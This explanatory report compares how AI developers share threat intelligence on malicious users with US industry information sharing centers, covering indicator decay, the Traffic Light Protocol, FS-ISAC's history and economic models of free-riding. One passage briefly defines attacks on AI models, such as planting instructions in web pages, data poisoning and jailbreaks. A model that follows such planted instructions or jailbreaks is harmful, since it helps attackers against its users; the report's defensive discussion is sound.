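# Sharing threat intelligence on malicious AI use, compared with cybersecurity information sharing and analysis centers

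## What threat intelligence is and why rival firms might share it

Threat intelligence is information about who is attacking or misusing computer systems, how they do it and what traces they leave. Organisations share it because an attacker who succeeds against one of them will often try the same tools on another. In the United States, banks, power companies and other industries have done this since 1999 through information sharing and analysis centers (ISACs), membership bodies that each serve a single industry. Since 2024, AI developers, the companies that build and offer the most capable general-purpose AI models, have also told each other and the public some of what they learn about criminals and state-backed groups among their users. Only a handful of these firms exist and they compete for the same customers, so it is unclear how much the older industries' experience applies to them.

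A hypothetical case shows why firms might share threat intelligence. A criminal group uses Developer A's chatbot to write fake invoices in six languages and fix a program that steals passwords. Developer A's investigators notice the pattern, trace fourteen accounts to the group and close them all. The next day, the group signs up with Developer B under new names. Developer B's staff don't know about the group, and the evidence that would identify it is in Developer A's files. They have to discover the group themselves, which may take weeks, while it continues to send fake invoices.

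A message on the Monday could have closed that gap. The aim of sharing is for "one organization's detection to become another's prevention", a phrase repeated in *Guide to Cyber Threat Information Sharing* (Johnson, Badger and colleagues, 2016), written for the US standards agency NIST. Developer A's own benefit is less obvious, since the message protects a competitor's service. The usual answer is that Developer A will want warnings in return. No single source covers much of what attackers do. *Investigating the Temporal Dynamics of Cyber Threat Intelligence* (Kodituwakku, Xu and colleagues, 2024) cites research in which the average overlap between similar threat feeds was no more than 4.5%.

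Firms that share intelligence can also benefit more quickly. *Decaying Indicators of Compromise* (Iklody, Wagener and colleagues, 2018) describes a community of 845 organisations that used MISP, a free platform for exchanging threat intelligence. By January 2018 its members had entered about 1.05 million items, and the software had found some 261,000 matches among them. Contributors learn from a match that someone else has met the same attacker. Iklody and colleagues, who help to run the community, consider this a major reason people contribute.

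### The layers of threat intelligence

Developer A's message could include indicators, the attacker's methods and the identity of the threat actor, meaning the person or group responsible. Indicators are the most concrete of these. They are technical traces, such as an internet address, a file fingerprint or an account pattern, that others can use to recognise the same actor. Methods are how the attacker carries out the attack.

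Security staff commonly rank indicators and methods by how hard they are for an attacker to change, an idea from Bianco's *The Pyramid of Pain* (2013). File fingerprints are at the bottom. Each is a short code computed from the whole content of a file, and changing a single bit of the file produces an entirely different code. Internet addresses come next, then domain names, then the small, distinctive traces that an attacker's software leaves on a machine or network, then the software itself. Methods are at the top, because an attacker who loses those has to learn a new way to work. Bianco drew the pyramid in some frustration at how defenders were using a new report from the security company Mandiant, which tied a hacking group to the Chinese army. They were busy with the report's list of domain names and paid little attention to an appendix on more than 40 of the group's tools.

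The more durable layers, such as tools and methods, have drawbacks. *Indicators of Compromise (IoCs) and Their Role in Attack Defence* (Paine, Whitehouse and colleagues, 2023) points out that a file fingerprint almost never causes a false alarm, whereas a tool or method may look like legitimate activity. Methods also take skilled people a long time to work out. In January 2023, AlienVault, an open sharing community, held about 5.5 million file fingerprints of one common type and profiles of 631 groups.

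*Learning When to Say Goodbye* (Tostes, Ventura and colleagues, 2023) measured how fast indicators go stale, using up to two years of records from a company with more than 300,000 employees. Only 5,789 of the roughly 14 million indicators on file ever matched anything the company saw. For email subjects and addresses, a 38-day watch would have caught 90% of the matches with about a twentieth of the monitoring of a 724-day watch. Fingerprints went longer between matches than internet addresses did, which seems to conflict with the pyramid, where fingerprints are the most fragile layer. The two rankings probably measure different things. An attacker can alter a file in seconds, but old copies keep circulating and still match, while an internet address passes to another customer and no longer points to the attacker.

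That other customer is why a stale indicator can do harm as well as waste time: the block now falls on someone innocent. Iklody and colleagues therefore propose a score for each indicator that falls to zero as it ages:

score = base score × (1 − (t/τ)^(1/δ))

Here t is the time since anyone last saw the indicator, τ is its expected lifetime, and δ sets how the score falls over that lifetime. With a base score of 80, a lifetime of seven days and a δ of one third, the score is still 70 at the halfway point, about 30 after six days and zero after seven. This pattern suits an internet address because the attacker is probably still using it in the first hours after a sighting, and moves on once enough defenders block it.

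Indicators can also arrive late. A serious flaw in MOVEit Transfer, a file-transfer product, was disclosed in June 2023. Kodituwakku and colleagues found that the 16 providers they followed took 30 days to publish any attackers' addresses linked to it. The first batch contained 44% of the 149 addresses eventually published, and 98% were out five days later. A list of addresses that arrives a month after the ban may be of little use to Developer B, but a description of how the group works would still help.

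An attacker's identity tends to be the longest-lasting kind of threat intelligence. APT33, a group that security firms regard as state-sponsored, has been active since at least 2015. Paine and colleagues recount how British officials and industry circulated five internet addresses and seven domain names for it, along with nine file fingerprints and email subject lines. A joint advisory by US, British and Australian agencies in November 2021 added three addresses and eight fingerprints, while the group's name stayed the same.

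The layers also differ in sensitivity, though not in a neat order. A file fingerprint reveals almost nothing about the sender. But many of an AI developer's indicators are account details, such as email addresses and payment cards, which may belong to victims of identity theft. To describe a method, Developer A may have to quote what users typed, and a reader could work out from the description which behaviour led to detection. Naming the wrong actor can lead to a lawsuit or a dispute with a foreign government, and even a correct name warns the group that somebody is watching.

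### The Traffic Light Protocol

Senders handle some of this by marking each message with a limit on how widely it may be shared. The usual marking system is the *Traffic Light Protocol (TLP)*, now in version 2.0, from FIRST, an international association of incident-response teams. A recipient who wants to share a message more widely than its label allows has to ask the sender first.

| Label | Who may receive the message |
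|---|---|
| TLP:RED | The individual recipients only; at a meeting, the people present |
| TLP:AMBER+STRICT | People in the recipient's organisation who need to know |
| TLP:AMBER | People in the recipient's organisation, and its clients, who need to know |
| TLP:GREEN | The recipient's wider community, but not through public channels |
| TLP:CLEAR | Anyone |

"Clients" here means people who get cybersecurity services from the recipient, so TLP:AMBER would not allow an AI developer to share the information with all its chatbot subscribers. The two amber labels are easy to mix up, and Paine and colleagues print them the wrong way round. Developer A would probably mark its list of fourteen accounts TLP:AMBER+STRICT, and might release a general description of the invoice scheme as TLP:CLEAR.

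The labels limit who may receive a message but not what the recipient does with it. A rival could follow TLP:AMBER+STRICT exactly and still use the contents to improve a product, unless the sender had added a condition forbidding it, which FIRST allows. The protocol also has no penalties, so it depends on people who expect to deal with each other again. In the experience of Paine and colleagues, sharers censor themselves more when a group is large, when many of its members have less expertise, and when members don't trust one another much.

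### What a sharing center does and what an AI developer sees

An ISAC lets firms in one industry share threat intelligence on an ongoing basis. A member that spots an attack reports it in confidence, and the center warns the other members, often without naming the firm that reported it. In 1998 the US government encouraged industries to set up these centers, but the private sector runs them. *An Economics Perspective on the Sharing of Information Related to Security Breaches*, an early paper by Gordon, Loeb and Lucyshyn, compares them to trade associations, which also collect information from competing firms and share it with all of them.

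A bank or a power company in such a center sees an attack when it arrives, such as a forged invoice, a strange login or a malicious program on a clerk's computer. An AI developer can see an earlier stage because the attacker is its customer. If people use the model through the developer's own website or programming interface, the developer can see their prompts and the model's answers, along with the account's sign-up details, the internet addresses behind each session and the means of payment. Investigators at Developer A can therefore read the group's draft invoices, notice that six accounts paid with the same card, and watch the group ask for help with a program that does not work yet. However, a developer that releases a model for download cannot see what people do with their copies, and some business contracts bar developers from keeping prompts. Developers also seldom learn whether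 an attack worked. The bank does know, which is one argument for exchanging intelligence across industries as well as within them.

### Free-riding and the costs of contributing

Free-riding means taking what others share while contributing little or nothing. If Developer B reads every warning from Developer A and never sends one, it is free-riding. Gordon and colleagues raise a deeper version of the problem, which economists later modelled formally: a firm may spend less on security because it hopes fellow members will supply the answers for free. Such a firm has no information to withhold. Members also cannot keep all the benefit of sharing to themselves. Johnson and colleagues observe that organisations that act on a warning leave the attacker fewer ways in, which gives some protection even to those that ignored it.

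It is harder to say how common free-riding is among security firms. Vasan, Benkraouda and colleagues (2026), in *A SoK for SoCs*, cite a measurement in which 67% of security vendors analysed threats but only 17% shared intelligence. Not all of this gap is necessarily free-riding, since some of the vendors that didn't share may have found it too expensive.

Preparing threat intelligence for sharing takes a lot of staff time. An analyst has to pick the attacker's traces out of ordinary activity, describe them in common terms, remove private details and convert the result into a format that the recipients' software accepts. When Vasan and colleagues questioned 18 practitioners at five organisations, 15 said they used scripts to analyse their records and 13 worked through them by hand, while only three used language models. Much of the difficulty is judgement, because the names of a victim's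 machine and an attacker's machine look alike, yet the analyst must delete the first and keep the second. Vasan and colleagues also tested three language models on the work, including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5. The models could assist with every step, but they recovered only a fraction of the indicators, and an expert still had to check the results.

Sharing threat intelligence also creates legal risks. Seventeen of the 18 practitioners cited the risk of exposing private information, more than cited any other difficulty. Leaving a person's name in shared data can breach privacy law, and a company's lawyers may respond by restricting what employees can share. AI developers also have to consider antitrust law, because they are competitors in regular private contact.

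Sending the message is also embarrassing for Developer A, which is in effect admitting that its model helped criminals for a while before anyone noticed. Reporting anonymously would reduce the embarrassment, but Johnson and colleagues warn that recipients may trust anonymous reports less and may be unable to tell whether two reports come from independent sources. Among half a dozen AI developers, anonymity might not be possible anyway, because details of the model or the accounts would often identify the sender.

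AI developers have more to lose by helping each other than two power companies in different states, which rarely compete. A developer that receives a rival's threat intelligence saves on investigators' wages and may pick up hints about how the rival's safeguards work and where they fail. The Frontier Model Forum (FMF), a non-profit industry body that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in July 2023, warns in *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) that sharing quickly loses its value if participants fear regulatory penalties, competitive disadvantage or legal liability. The FMF's members would benefit from legal protection, so it has an interest in stressing liability.

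### Attacks on AI models and attacks with AI models

People use "AI threat" to mean either an attack on an AI model or the use of a model to attack other people. In the first case, someone may steal the model, corrupt the data it learns from, or plant instructions in a web page for the model to follow when it reads the page. The invoice group is an example of the second. *AI Incident Management* (Raunak and Cihon, 2026), a set of workshop slides on responding to AI incidents, describes the AI as the object of an attack in the first case and the subject in the second, where its use causes harm elsewhere. One of its examples of misuse is a state actor that runs offensive cyber operations through several accounts with one AI provider.

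Stealing a model and misusing it harm different people, which affects a developer's reasons to share intelligence. When a thief copies a model, the developer is the victim, so it has strong reason to fix the vulnerability and to want information about the thief from others, much like a bank in an ISAC. When a criminal uses the model to write fake invoices, the victims are the firms that pay the invoices, and they may never learn that a model was involved. The developer's own loss is mostly to its reputation, so it has less reason to investigate, and many of the people who would benefit from its findings don't work for AI developers.

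Some cases involve both an attack on AI and misuse of it. A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a model to ignore its safeguards, and a group that uses one to obtain malicious code has attacked the model and then attacked with it. Adversarial distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of another company's model, at scale and against that company's terms of service, is also hard to classify. Raunak and Cihon list model theft among attacks on AI, but they class a threat actor's use of distillation to make an uncensored model as misuse. The distinction can also determine what an agreement covers. The Frontier Model Forum (FMF) describes "threats" under its members' voluntary agreement of March 2025 as those directed at unauthorized access to frontier models or manipulation of them. That description might not cover fourteen accounts that wrote fake invoices with ordinary prompts.

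## 1998 to 2014: How the sharing centers were set up and who took part

The US sharing centers go back to *Presidential Decision Directive/NSC-63* (1998), an order President Clinton signed that May. He wanted the country to be able to protect its power, banking, telecommunications and other essential systems from deliberate attack within five years. Companies owned many of these systems, so an annex told officials to "strongly encourage" the owners to create an information sharing and analysis center. The directive described a single center and left its design to the private sector, but industries set up their own. There were 15 by July 2004, according to *Critical Infrastructure Protection* (2004), a report from GAO (then called the General Accounting Office), which audits federal programs for Congress.

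The White House suggested the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the federal health agency that tracks outbreaks, as a model. Besides passing on warnings, a center would establish what normal activity looked like and keep a library of past cases. It would have no power to regulate or prosecute, and the White House preferred that joining be voluntary. The directive also commissioned studies of whether companies could be liable for what they shared and whether any laws might stop them from sharing, so officials expected these objections before any center existed.

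The plan made the National Infrastructure Protection Center (NIPC), part of the FBI, the centers' main contact in government. This was awkward because a bank that shared news of a break-in might inadvertently report it to law enforcement as well.

The financial industry set up the first center, as the trade magazine *Bank Systems & Technology* reported. This center, the Financial Services ISAC (FS-ISAC), opened in October 1999 with a watch desk staffed around the clock. Its best-known early success came in May 2000, when the ILOVEYOU virus was spreading by e-mail. According to GAO's *Critical Infrastructure Protection* (2003), FS-ISAC collected reports of the virus and alerted its members several hours before the National Infrastructure Protection Center (NIPC) knew of the threat.

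The information technology center, IT-ISAC, followed in December 2000. Its founding members paid for it and a contractor ran it. For a companion report of February 2003, also called *Critical Infrastructure Protection*, GAO asked IT-ISAC and four other centers about their progress on the tasks in Clinton's directive. Only IT-ISAC said it had established baseline statistics. The energy and water centers were exchanging information only within their own industries.

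### One report's path through FS-ISAC

The 2022 version of FS-ISAC's *Operating Rules* describes how the center now handles a member's report. The software has changed since the early years, but the watch desk was already sorting reports and sending out alerts by 2004.

Suppose the accounts department of a mid-sized bank receives a convincing e-mail from a fake payroll company, and the attachment installs a program that contacts an unfamiliar internet address. An analyst at the bank could enter the address, the file's fingerprint and a short account of what happened in SHARE, the center's application for threat intelligence. She could also e-mail the center's staff. Submission is voluntary for every member. A news article about the gang behind the e-mail would count as a submission only if she could tie it to something at her own bank.

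The software checks that the report comes from a genuine member and extracts the indicators. The alert sent to other members leaves out the bank's name unless the bank has expressly agreed to be named, though the center knows who sent the report. Recipients may not trust anonymous reports, so the check assures them that the warning came from a vetted bank, even if they can't tell which one. FS-ISAC gives the same reason for authenticating senders in a separate forum it runs for central banks and regulators.

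The center then compares the address and the fingerprint with earlier reports and with databases it subscribes to, and its staff assess the submission. If several banks have encountered the same fake payroll company, the staff may write a longer report on the whole campaign.

The alert also needs a label from the Traffic Light Protocol. If the analyst doesn't choose one, the label defaults to AMBER, which at FS-ISAC allows sharing with contractors who have a duty of confidence, but not with clients. The center then sends the alert to preset groups, which can be based on a member's region, interests or level of membership. Members can also receive the indicators through an automated feed directly into their security systems.

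Feedback is the least structured stage. Members can discuss an alert in the center's chat system, and those in the top five tiers can join twice-monthly calls about current threats. But recipients are not required to tell the sender whether they found the address on their own networks. The analyst may therefore never learn that her report stopped an attack at another bank, and miss the quickest reward for sending it.

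### Membership rules, fees and penalties

Only regulated financial firms and their trade associations can be full members of FS-ISAC. The center's staff decide who is eligible and check applicants through trusted third parties, according to *Protecting The Financial Services Critical Infrastructure and Beyond*, a LEADERS magazine interview with the center's head. Regulators cannot use the members' channels, except for authorised staff who need the information for a purpose such as defending the regulator's own systems. Government agencies receive a member's report only if that member agrees. In 2004, the center allowed no government or police access to its database.

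Both FS-ISAC and IT-ISAC charged by level of service. GAO recorded the annual fees in testimony to Congress in April 2004:

| Level | FS-ISAC | IT-ISAC |
|---|---|---|
| Highest | $50,000 | $40,000 |
| Second | $25,000 | $25,000 |
| Third | $10,000 | $5,000 |
| Fourth | $750 | $1,000 |
| Lowest | Free | Free |

At FS-ISAC, a firm that paid $10,000 or more could join the fortnightly calls on new threats and use more of the website. Ten years later, the top fee had barely changed, at $49,950. More recently, FS-ISAC has based its fees on a firm's industry and size, so a large bank can no longer pay the same as a small one by choosing a lower level of service.

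The penalties are weaker than the confidentiality rules might suggest. Members must keep shared information secure, use it only to protect themselves, report any loss at once and return it when they no longer need it. A firm that leaves is still bound by the labels on what it received. Disputes over breaches go to a single arbitrator, in New York for North American firms, and the proceedings are secret. A member can be expelled and lose the year's remaining fees for breaching the antitrust guidelines, such as by discussing prices, but the rules set no fixed penalty for a leak. A member deciding whether to report an embarrassing break-in would probably care more about leaks than about antitrust breaches.

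### Who joined and who contributed

At the start of 2003, FS-ISAC had 61 members, which by its own account controlled more than 90% of the industry's assets. But the country had more than 25,000 financial firms, and the center's officials told GAO that only 0.2% of them were members in March 2003. Small firms and insurance companies were especially scarce. Membership had grown to 200 by April 2004, but the members' share of assets was still about 90%, so the newcomers must have been mostly small.

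FS-ISAC also told GAO that its coverage of the industry had reached 30% in March 2004, three months after it introduced a new membership scheme. Trade associations could now pay $10,000 for a licence to forward the most urgent alerts to their own members. The 30% included firms that received alerts only in this way, so it is not comparable with the earlier figure of 0.2%. Full members were still less than 1% of the industry, and the other firms received alerts but did not send information back.

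Membership itself grew a great deal later in the decade. *Rethinking FS-ISAC* (Liu, Zafar and Au, 2013) reports more than 7,000 members in June 2010, and an undated CUNA Mutual fact sheet for credit unions gives a similar figure. That is still fewer than the roughly 8,000 firms receiving alerts in 2004, so part of the growth may have come from firms that replaced an association's alerts with a cheap or free membership of their own.

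Large firms remained more likely to join. Weiss (2014), in *Legislation to Facilitate Cybersecurity Information Sharing*, a study for the Congressional Research Service, cites a survey by New York State's financial regulator in which 60% of large banking organisations and 25% of small ones belonged to FS-ISAC. Free membership had been available for a decade by then, so the fee can't have been the only thing keeping small banks away. Some may have had no staff to read alerts and act on them.

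IT-ISAC is more relevant to AI developers because its members sell competing technology and many of them are very large. In 2004 it claimed to represent 85 to 90% of its industry, but it based this on products, saying that its members made 90% of desktop operating systems and 85% of routers. One or two big companies could account for most of either figure. Weiss found only 33 members in 2014. The security companies Symantec and FireEye belonged, but Google, Apple, Facebook, Adobe and Mozilla did not. Google and Facebook had indirect contact with IT-ISAC, which exchanged information with a broader industry council whose alliances reached both companies. Google, which had chosen not to join IT-ISAC, later helped found the Frontier Model Forum.

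The electricity industry's center had the most complete membership. The North American Electric Reliability Council, an industry body, ran it and paid for it from its own budget, and nearly all the council's members took part. They didn't have to find a new organisation, judge whether it was trustworthy or persuade their managers to pay for it.

None of these figures measures how many members submitted anything. GAO counted members, assets and, for public transport, passengers, and Weiss also reported membership. The closest thing to a count of incidents comes from a rule that, from June 2000, required banks and other deposit-taking institutions to report computer intrusions to their regulators. They had made 656 reports by the end of May 2002. Banks therefore had plenty of intrusions to tell each other about, but how much of this information reached FS-ISAC is unknown.

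As of April 2001, FS-ISAC had received information from NIPC but provided none in return. GAO attributed this to incompatible reporting systems and concerns about confidentiality. This looks like free-riding, though the center's members might have said they were protecting themselves from the FBI.

### Why firms held back

The centers gave GAO three legal reasons why they were reluctant to share. The public might obtain their reports from the government under the Freedom of Information Act, exchanges between competitors might break antitrust law, and someone might sue the company that disclosed the information. But the council that represented most of the centers thought practical and commercial considerations were perhaps the greatest barrier. It said in 2004 that the benefits of sharing are "often difficult to discern", while the risks and costs are "direct and foreseeable".

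This is a better explanation than the law alone, because it also covers firms whose lawyers have no objection to sharing. Suppose a bank reports a break-in. Its staff spend an afternoon on the report, and the bank's name may later leak, while the attack that the report prevents would probably have hit another bank. Weiss adds that competitors face a particular difficulty, because firms that make similar products with similar technology have the most to learn from each other but also the most to lose by helping.

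The government also disappointed the centers, most of which wanted its warnings to be more specific and timely. One center told GAO that warnings from the Department of Homeland Security arrived at the same time as news reports or later, sometimes with less detail. The Department of Energy was collecting information about hackers but not passing it to the centers or to companies. Firms that sent reports to the government therefore had little reason to expect a useful reply.

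### The remedies that centers tried

FS-ISAC responded to its low membership with the new scheme of December 2003, to which the Treasury contributed $2 million. The scheme included free membership and licensed alerts. The center also planned to recruit members through events in 24 cities and aimed to deliver urgent alerts to 99% of the industry by the end of 2005. It wanted regulators to add membership to their audit checklists, so that examiners would ask each bank whether it belonged.

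Other centers tried to make joining cheaper or simpler. The Environmental Protection Agency gave the water center $2 million, partly to bring in smaller utilities, and a federal grant let transit agencies join their center for free. The center for oil and gas companies became a charity to remove barriers to membership. Ten centers told GAO that government funding was important for purposes including recruiting members.

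The government meanwhile worked on confidentiality. In June 2002, FS-ISAC and NIPC signed an agreement to exchange information, and fortnightly briefings followed. The Homeland Security Act, passed that November, protected information about critical infrastructure that companies volunteered to the new department. It exempted this information from freedom of information requests and introduced penalties for officials who disclosed it improperly.

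Nearly all of the money made it cheaper to join a center or receive alerts, and very little rewarded members for contributing. A 2014 bill in Congress would likewise have given companies a tax credit for the full cost of joining a center, even if they read everything and reported nothing. Weiss found that the centers usually had no way to stop members from doing this. Small informal groups can drop people who only take information, but this is hard for a center that wants to reach 99% of an industry.

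FS-ISAC's current rules include a modest reward for sharing. Members can apply to sit on the committees that set the threat level for each region, and the center considers how much an applicant has shared. A seat brings status, which probably matters more to an individual analyst than to the bank.

### The attacks on banks in 2012 and 2013

From September 2012 into 2013, attackers repeatedly flooded the websites of large US banks with traffic until customers could not reach them. In 2016, US prosecutors charged seven Iranians over the campaign. If Liu and colleagues are right, FS-ISAC already had more than 7,000 members two years before the main wave, so these denial-of-service attacks don't explain its growth to that size.

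Banks seem to have changed how they used the center. Weiss, citing a White House statement of April 2014, writes that FS-ISAC had helped its members combat denial-of-service attacks. This suggests that members cooperated during attacks, but it does not show how many banks supplied information and how many only received it. Also in April 2014, the two federal antitrust agencies published a policy statement on sharing cybersecurity information, and the Justice Department said that it would not treat generally accepted forms of sharing as anticompetitive.

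The most natural explanation for closer cooperation is that the banks faced the same attackers. The attackers moved from bank to bank, so a list of the machines sending the traffic could help the next target within hours. Banks also had less to lose by telling their rivals about these attacks, because everyone could see when a website was down, whereas a bank can hide a theft of data for months.

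Retailers faced a shared threat soon afterwards and did less well. Thieves stole more than 40 million payment card details from Target in late 2013. The outline of that attack was widely known by the time Home Depot suffered a similar one in 2014, when attackers again got in through a supplier. A shared threat therefore isn't enough if companies don't receive the right details or don't act on them. Retailers then had little experience of sharing through a center. Target joined FS-ISAC, where it was eligible because it owned a bank, and Weiss describes it as the first retail member.

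Personal trust among analysts probably helped the banks too. FS-ISAC held regular calls and two members-only conferences a year, so staff at different banks had met before the attacks began. Many of the analysts could have known each other when the center had 61 members, but not when it had 7,000, and people tend to say less in large groups. So trust would explain good cooperation within a core of big banks better than it explains the center's growth. The center also used smaller groups for some of its alerts, which is consistent with this explanation.

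Anonymity is a weaker explanation for a change in 2012, because FS-ISAC had promised confidentiality from its early days. Gordon and colleagues quote its first website, which called the center "a confidential venue", and ask why a member would still fully reveal its breaches. Some other centers, including those for defense contractors and for oil and gas companies, also let members report anonymously. Many firms might refuse to report without anonymity, but anonymity alone does not give them a reason to report.

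Pressure from regulators fits the membership figures fairly well. Banks were used to supervision, the center had tried since 2004 to get membership onto examiners' checklists, and New York's regulator was asking banks about it by 2014. Technology companies had no comparable regulator, and most of the biggest stayed out of IT-ISAC. But this kind of pressure is likely to increase membership faster than reporting, because an examiner can check whether a bank is a member more easily than whether it has shared everything useful. The pressure also didn't reach every bank, since three quarters of New York's small banks had not joined.

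### A center that failed and a center that grew

The food industry's center opened in February 2002 with the backing of more than 40 trade associations, nominally broader support than FS-ISAC had. It had no funding, and volunteers from the associations ran it. GAO found in 2004 that it dealt only with physical threats and had no analysts of its own, because members were worried about privacy. It relied on the Department of Homeland Security for analysis and sent its messages by ordinary e-mail while it worked on a secure system. The center later closed, which Weiss attributes to a lack of information sharing.

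These problems probably reinforced each other. Members who don't trust a center with their data won't let it analyse that data, and without analysis the center can only forward what the government sends. Members then have little reason to read its messages and even less to contribute. FS-ISAC had paying members and a staffed watch desk from early on, and within its first year it could show members a concrete result when it warned of the ILOVEYOU virus before the FBI's center did.

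The two industries differed in almost every way, so money and analysts may not explain why their centers fared differently. Banks lose money directly to hackers, were already reporting intrusions to regulators and had a few giant firms that could pay $50,000 a year. Food companies in 2002 were more worried about someone poisoning the supply. IT-ISAC also gives reason to doubt that money is enough, since it had fees, a contractor and round-the-clock analysis, and had 33 members after 14 years. The membership figures don't show whether it needed a regulator behind it or whether 33 technology companies were enough for its purposes.

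They also cannot show that joining made anyone safer. Big banks with good security teams were the most likely to join, and they would have been better protected than small banks anyway. Liu and colleagues cast doubt on the benefit of joining by naming several companies that belonged to FS-ISAC and suffered serious breaches. But they do not say whether the companies were members when the breaches happened, and their list apparently includes the retailer TJX, which conflicts with Weiss's statement that Target was the first retailer to join. To separate the explanations, a researcher would need to know how many reports each member sent before and after a single change, such as an examiner first asking about membership. The early reviews do not contain these records.

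## 2003 to 2013: Economic models of sharing and free-riding

Economists lacked good records of who reported what, so they tried to work out from theory what a self-interested member of a sharing center would do. Gordon, Loeb and Lucyshyn (2003) built one of the first formal models in *Sharing Information on Computer Systems Security*. In their model, sharing lets firms reach the same security for less money, but each firm saves even more if it receives information and sends none.

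### Why a firm gains by withholding

The model has two firms. Firm 1 loses an amount L1 if attackers get into its systems, and it spends x1 on security to make this less likely. Each extra dollar helps less than the one before. Firm 1 also shares a portion θ1 of what it learns, from 0 (nothing) to 1 (everything), and firm 2 does the same. If firm 2 spends x2 and shares θ2, firm 1 gets θ2x2 worth of help for free. It then picks the spending that minimises its expected total cost:

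cost = P(x1, θ2x2) × L1 + x1

P is the chance of a breach. In the simplest version, a dollar's worth of help protects firm 1 exactly as well as a dollar of its own spending. If it would have spent x1* with no help, it now spends only the difference, x1* − θ2x2. Firm 2 reasons in the same way, and they settle at

x1 = (x1* − θ2x2*) / (1 − θ1θ2)

with a matching formula for firm 2.

Gordon and colleagues give an example in which two firms would spend 10 and 8 without sharing. Firm 1 then shares a quarter of its information and firm 2 shares half. The formula gives spending of 6.86 and 6.29 (the paper prints 6.99 for firm 1, apparently a slip). The chances of a breach stay at about 1.4% and 2%, while the firms' combined spending falls from 18 to about 13.

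Security stays exactly the same only in this simple version. In general, sharing can raise or lower it. Suppose the chance of a breach is 1/((x1 + 1)(y + 1)), where x1 is firm 1's spending and y is the help that arrives from firm 2. With 100 at stake, firm 1 alone would spend 9 and face a 10% chance of a breach. If y is 1, it spends about 6.1 and the chance falls to about 7%. But Gordon and colleagues construct a case in which firm 1 cuts its spending so far that the chance of a breach rises slightly, from 0.185% to 0.194%, even though its total cost falls. A center can therefore save its members money while making them less safe, which would matter to customers and other outsiders, whose losses the model doesn't count.

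All this assumes that the center can make its members share. The table, calculated from the paper's formulas, shows each firm's expected total cost in the numerical example if firms can withhold information.

| | Firm 2 shares half | Firm 2 shares nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Firm 1 shares a quarter | Firm 1: 12.9; firm 2: 11.3 | Firm 1: 16; firm 2: 10.5 |
| Firm 1 shares nothing | Firm 1: 12; firm 2: 13 | Firm 1: 16; firm 2: 13 |

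If firm 2 shares, firm 1 can cut its cost from 12.9 to 12 by withholding its own information. Sending information costs nothing in this model, so the saving comes from firm 2's response. Without firm 1's information, firm 2 spends 8 instead of 6.29, and firm 1 receives half the benefit of that larger budget. Firm 2 has the same incentive to withhold. Gordon and colleagues conclude that firms left to choose will share nothing, which leaves their costs at 16 and 13, the same as without the center.

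Once firm 2 withholds, firm 1 pays 16 whether it shares or withholds, so it has no reason to prefer one over the other. Even a small cost of writing reports would then stop it from sharing.

Two firms that share would still free-ride by spending too little on security, because neither counts the benefit to the other. In the example, spending of 6.41 and 8.45 would be best for the pair. Sharing alone cuts their combined cost from 29 to 24.1, and ideal spending would cut it only a little further, to 23.7, so nearly all the gain comes from getting the firms to share.

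As a remedy, Gordon and colleagues suggest that the center charge each firm for the other's actual breach losses and pay each firm a fixed subsidy equal to what those losses would average if everyone behaved ideally. A firm that withheld information would then pay for the resulting damage. The center would have to verify every loss and know how each firm's spending affects its risk, which would be difficult because firms may not report breaches at all. The paper cites a 2002 survey in which about 48% of respondents said their company notified no one after a security incident, and fewer than 10% said it notified an ISAC.

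Gordon and colleagues left rivalry out of their model, so a firm doesn't win customers when the other firm suffers a breach. They acknowledge that a firm that profits from a competitor's breach has an obvious reason not to help prevent it, but they wanted to look for subtler barriers to sharing.

### When rivals compete on price

Rivalry might be expected to make firms share less. Gal-Or and Ghose (2005), in *The Economic Incentives for Sharing Security Information*, found that it can do the opposite. Their two firms sell competing products. Each decides how much to invest in security (t) and what portion of its information to share (s), and then they set prices. Firm 1's sales are

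q1 = a − b1p1 + b2p2 + B1

where p1 and p2 are the prices. The number b1 measures how many sales firm 1 loses when it raises its own price, and b2 how many it gains when firm 2 raises its price. The closer the products are as substitutes, the larger b2 is. B1 is the effect of security on firm 1's sales:

B1 = t1 − kt2 + dt2s2 − g(s1, s2)

Customers like firm 1's own investment, but some leave if firm 2 invests more, which the k term represents. The d term represents the reassurance customers feel when firm 2 shares what it knows with firm 1. The last term, g, represents the harm from leaks, since information firm 1 shares may get out and frighten its customers. Firms had reason to worry about leaks. In January 2003, the security company Next Generation Software Services cut its ties with CERT, a government-sponsored reporting center. It claimed that CERT had passed on vulnerability information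 the company had reported, and that potential competitors had received it.

Firm 1 therefore helps firm 2 by sharing and risks hurting itself. It shares anyway because customers then trust firm 2 more, so firm 2 can charge more, and firm 1 can raise its own price without losing as many customers. Up to a point, firm 1 gains more from this than it loses from leaks.

A simplified case shows what determines how much the firms share. Suppose the firms are identical and leaks cost each of them ms², where m is a constant. Each then shares

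s = b2dt / (4b1m)

For a given investment, doubling b2 doubles sharing, so firms share more when their products are closer substitutes. They also share more when they invest more, because a firm with better security has more useful information to share. Gal-Or and Ghose find that if one firm increases its sharing or its investment, the other increases both, provided k is not too large. Economists call such choices strategic complements. In the model by Gordon and colleagues, by contrast, a firm that receives help spends less.

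The formula also implies that firms whose products don't compete share nothing, because b2 is then zero and neither firm gains from the other's higher price. Yet the electricity industry's center, whose members rarely compete, had much fuller membership than IT-ISAC, whose members do compete. Membership is not the same as sharing, but this contrast doesn't support the model. The prediction that larger firms share more fits the membership evidence better, since large banks were more likely than small ones to join FS-ISAC.

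Some of the firms' gain comes from customers, who pay higher prices. Gal-Or and Ghose still find that society is better off with sharing, but they want the law to stop a center's members from coordinating prices.

### Why the two models disagree

Gal-Or and Ghose attribute the disagreement to customers. In the earlier model, sharing affects only the cost of security, while in theirs it can also increase sales. They test this explanation by changing their assumptions. If d is negative, meaning that a rival's sharing puts off firm 1's customers, neither firm shares anything. The simplified formula gives the same result when d is zero, meaning that customers are indifferent to the rival's sharing.

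Free-riding can also return when the cost of security grows with sales, for instance when a firm pays an outside security company by volume. If firm 1 helps firm 2, firm 2's cost on every sale falls, and it can use the saving to undercut firm 1. An AI developer that screens every conversation for misuse probably has costs of this kind.

The optimistic result therefore depends heavily on whether customers notice sharing and reward it. Gal-Or and Ghose had in mind security companies such as Symantec, which sold to corporations like Citibank and Procter & Gamble. Such buyers might well ask whether a supplier belongs to IT-ISAC. Someone choosing a bank account or a chatbot is unlikely to know whether the provider shares information, so the model by Gordon and colleagues seems to fit those markets better.

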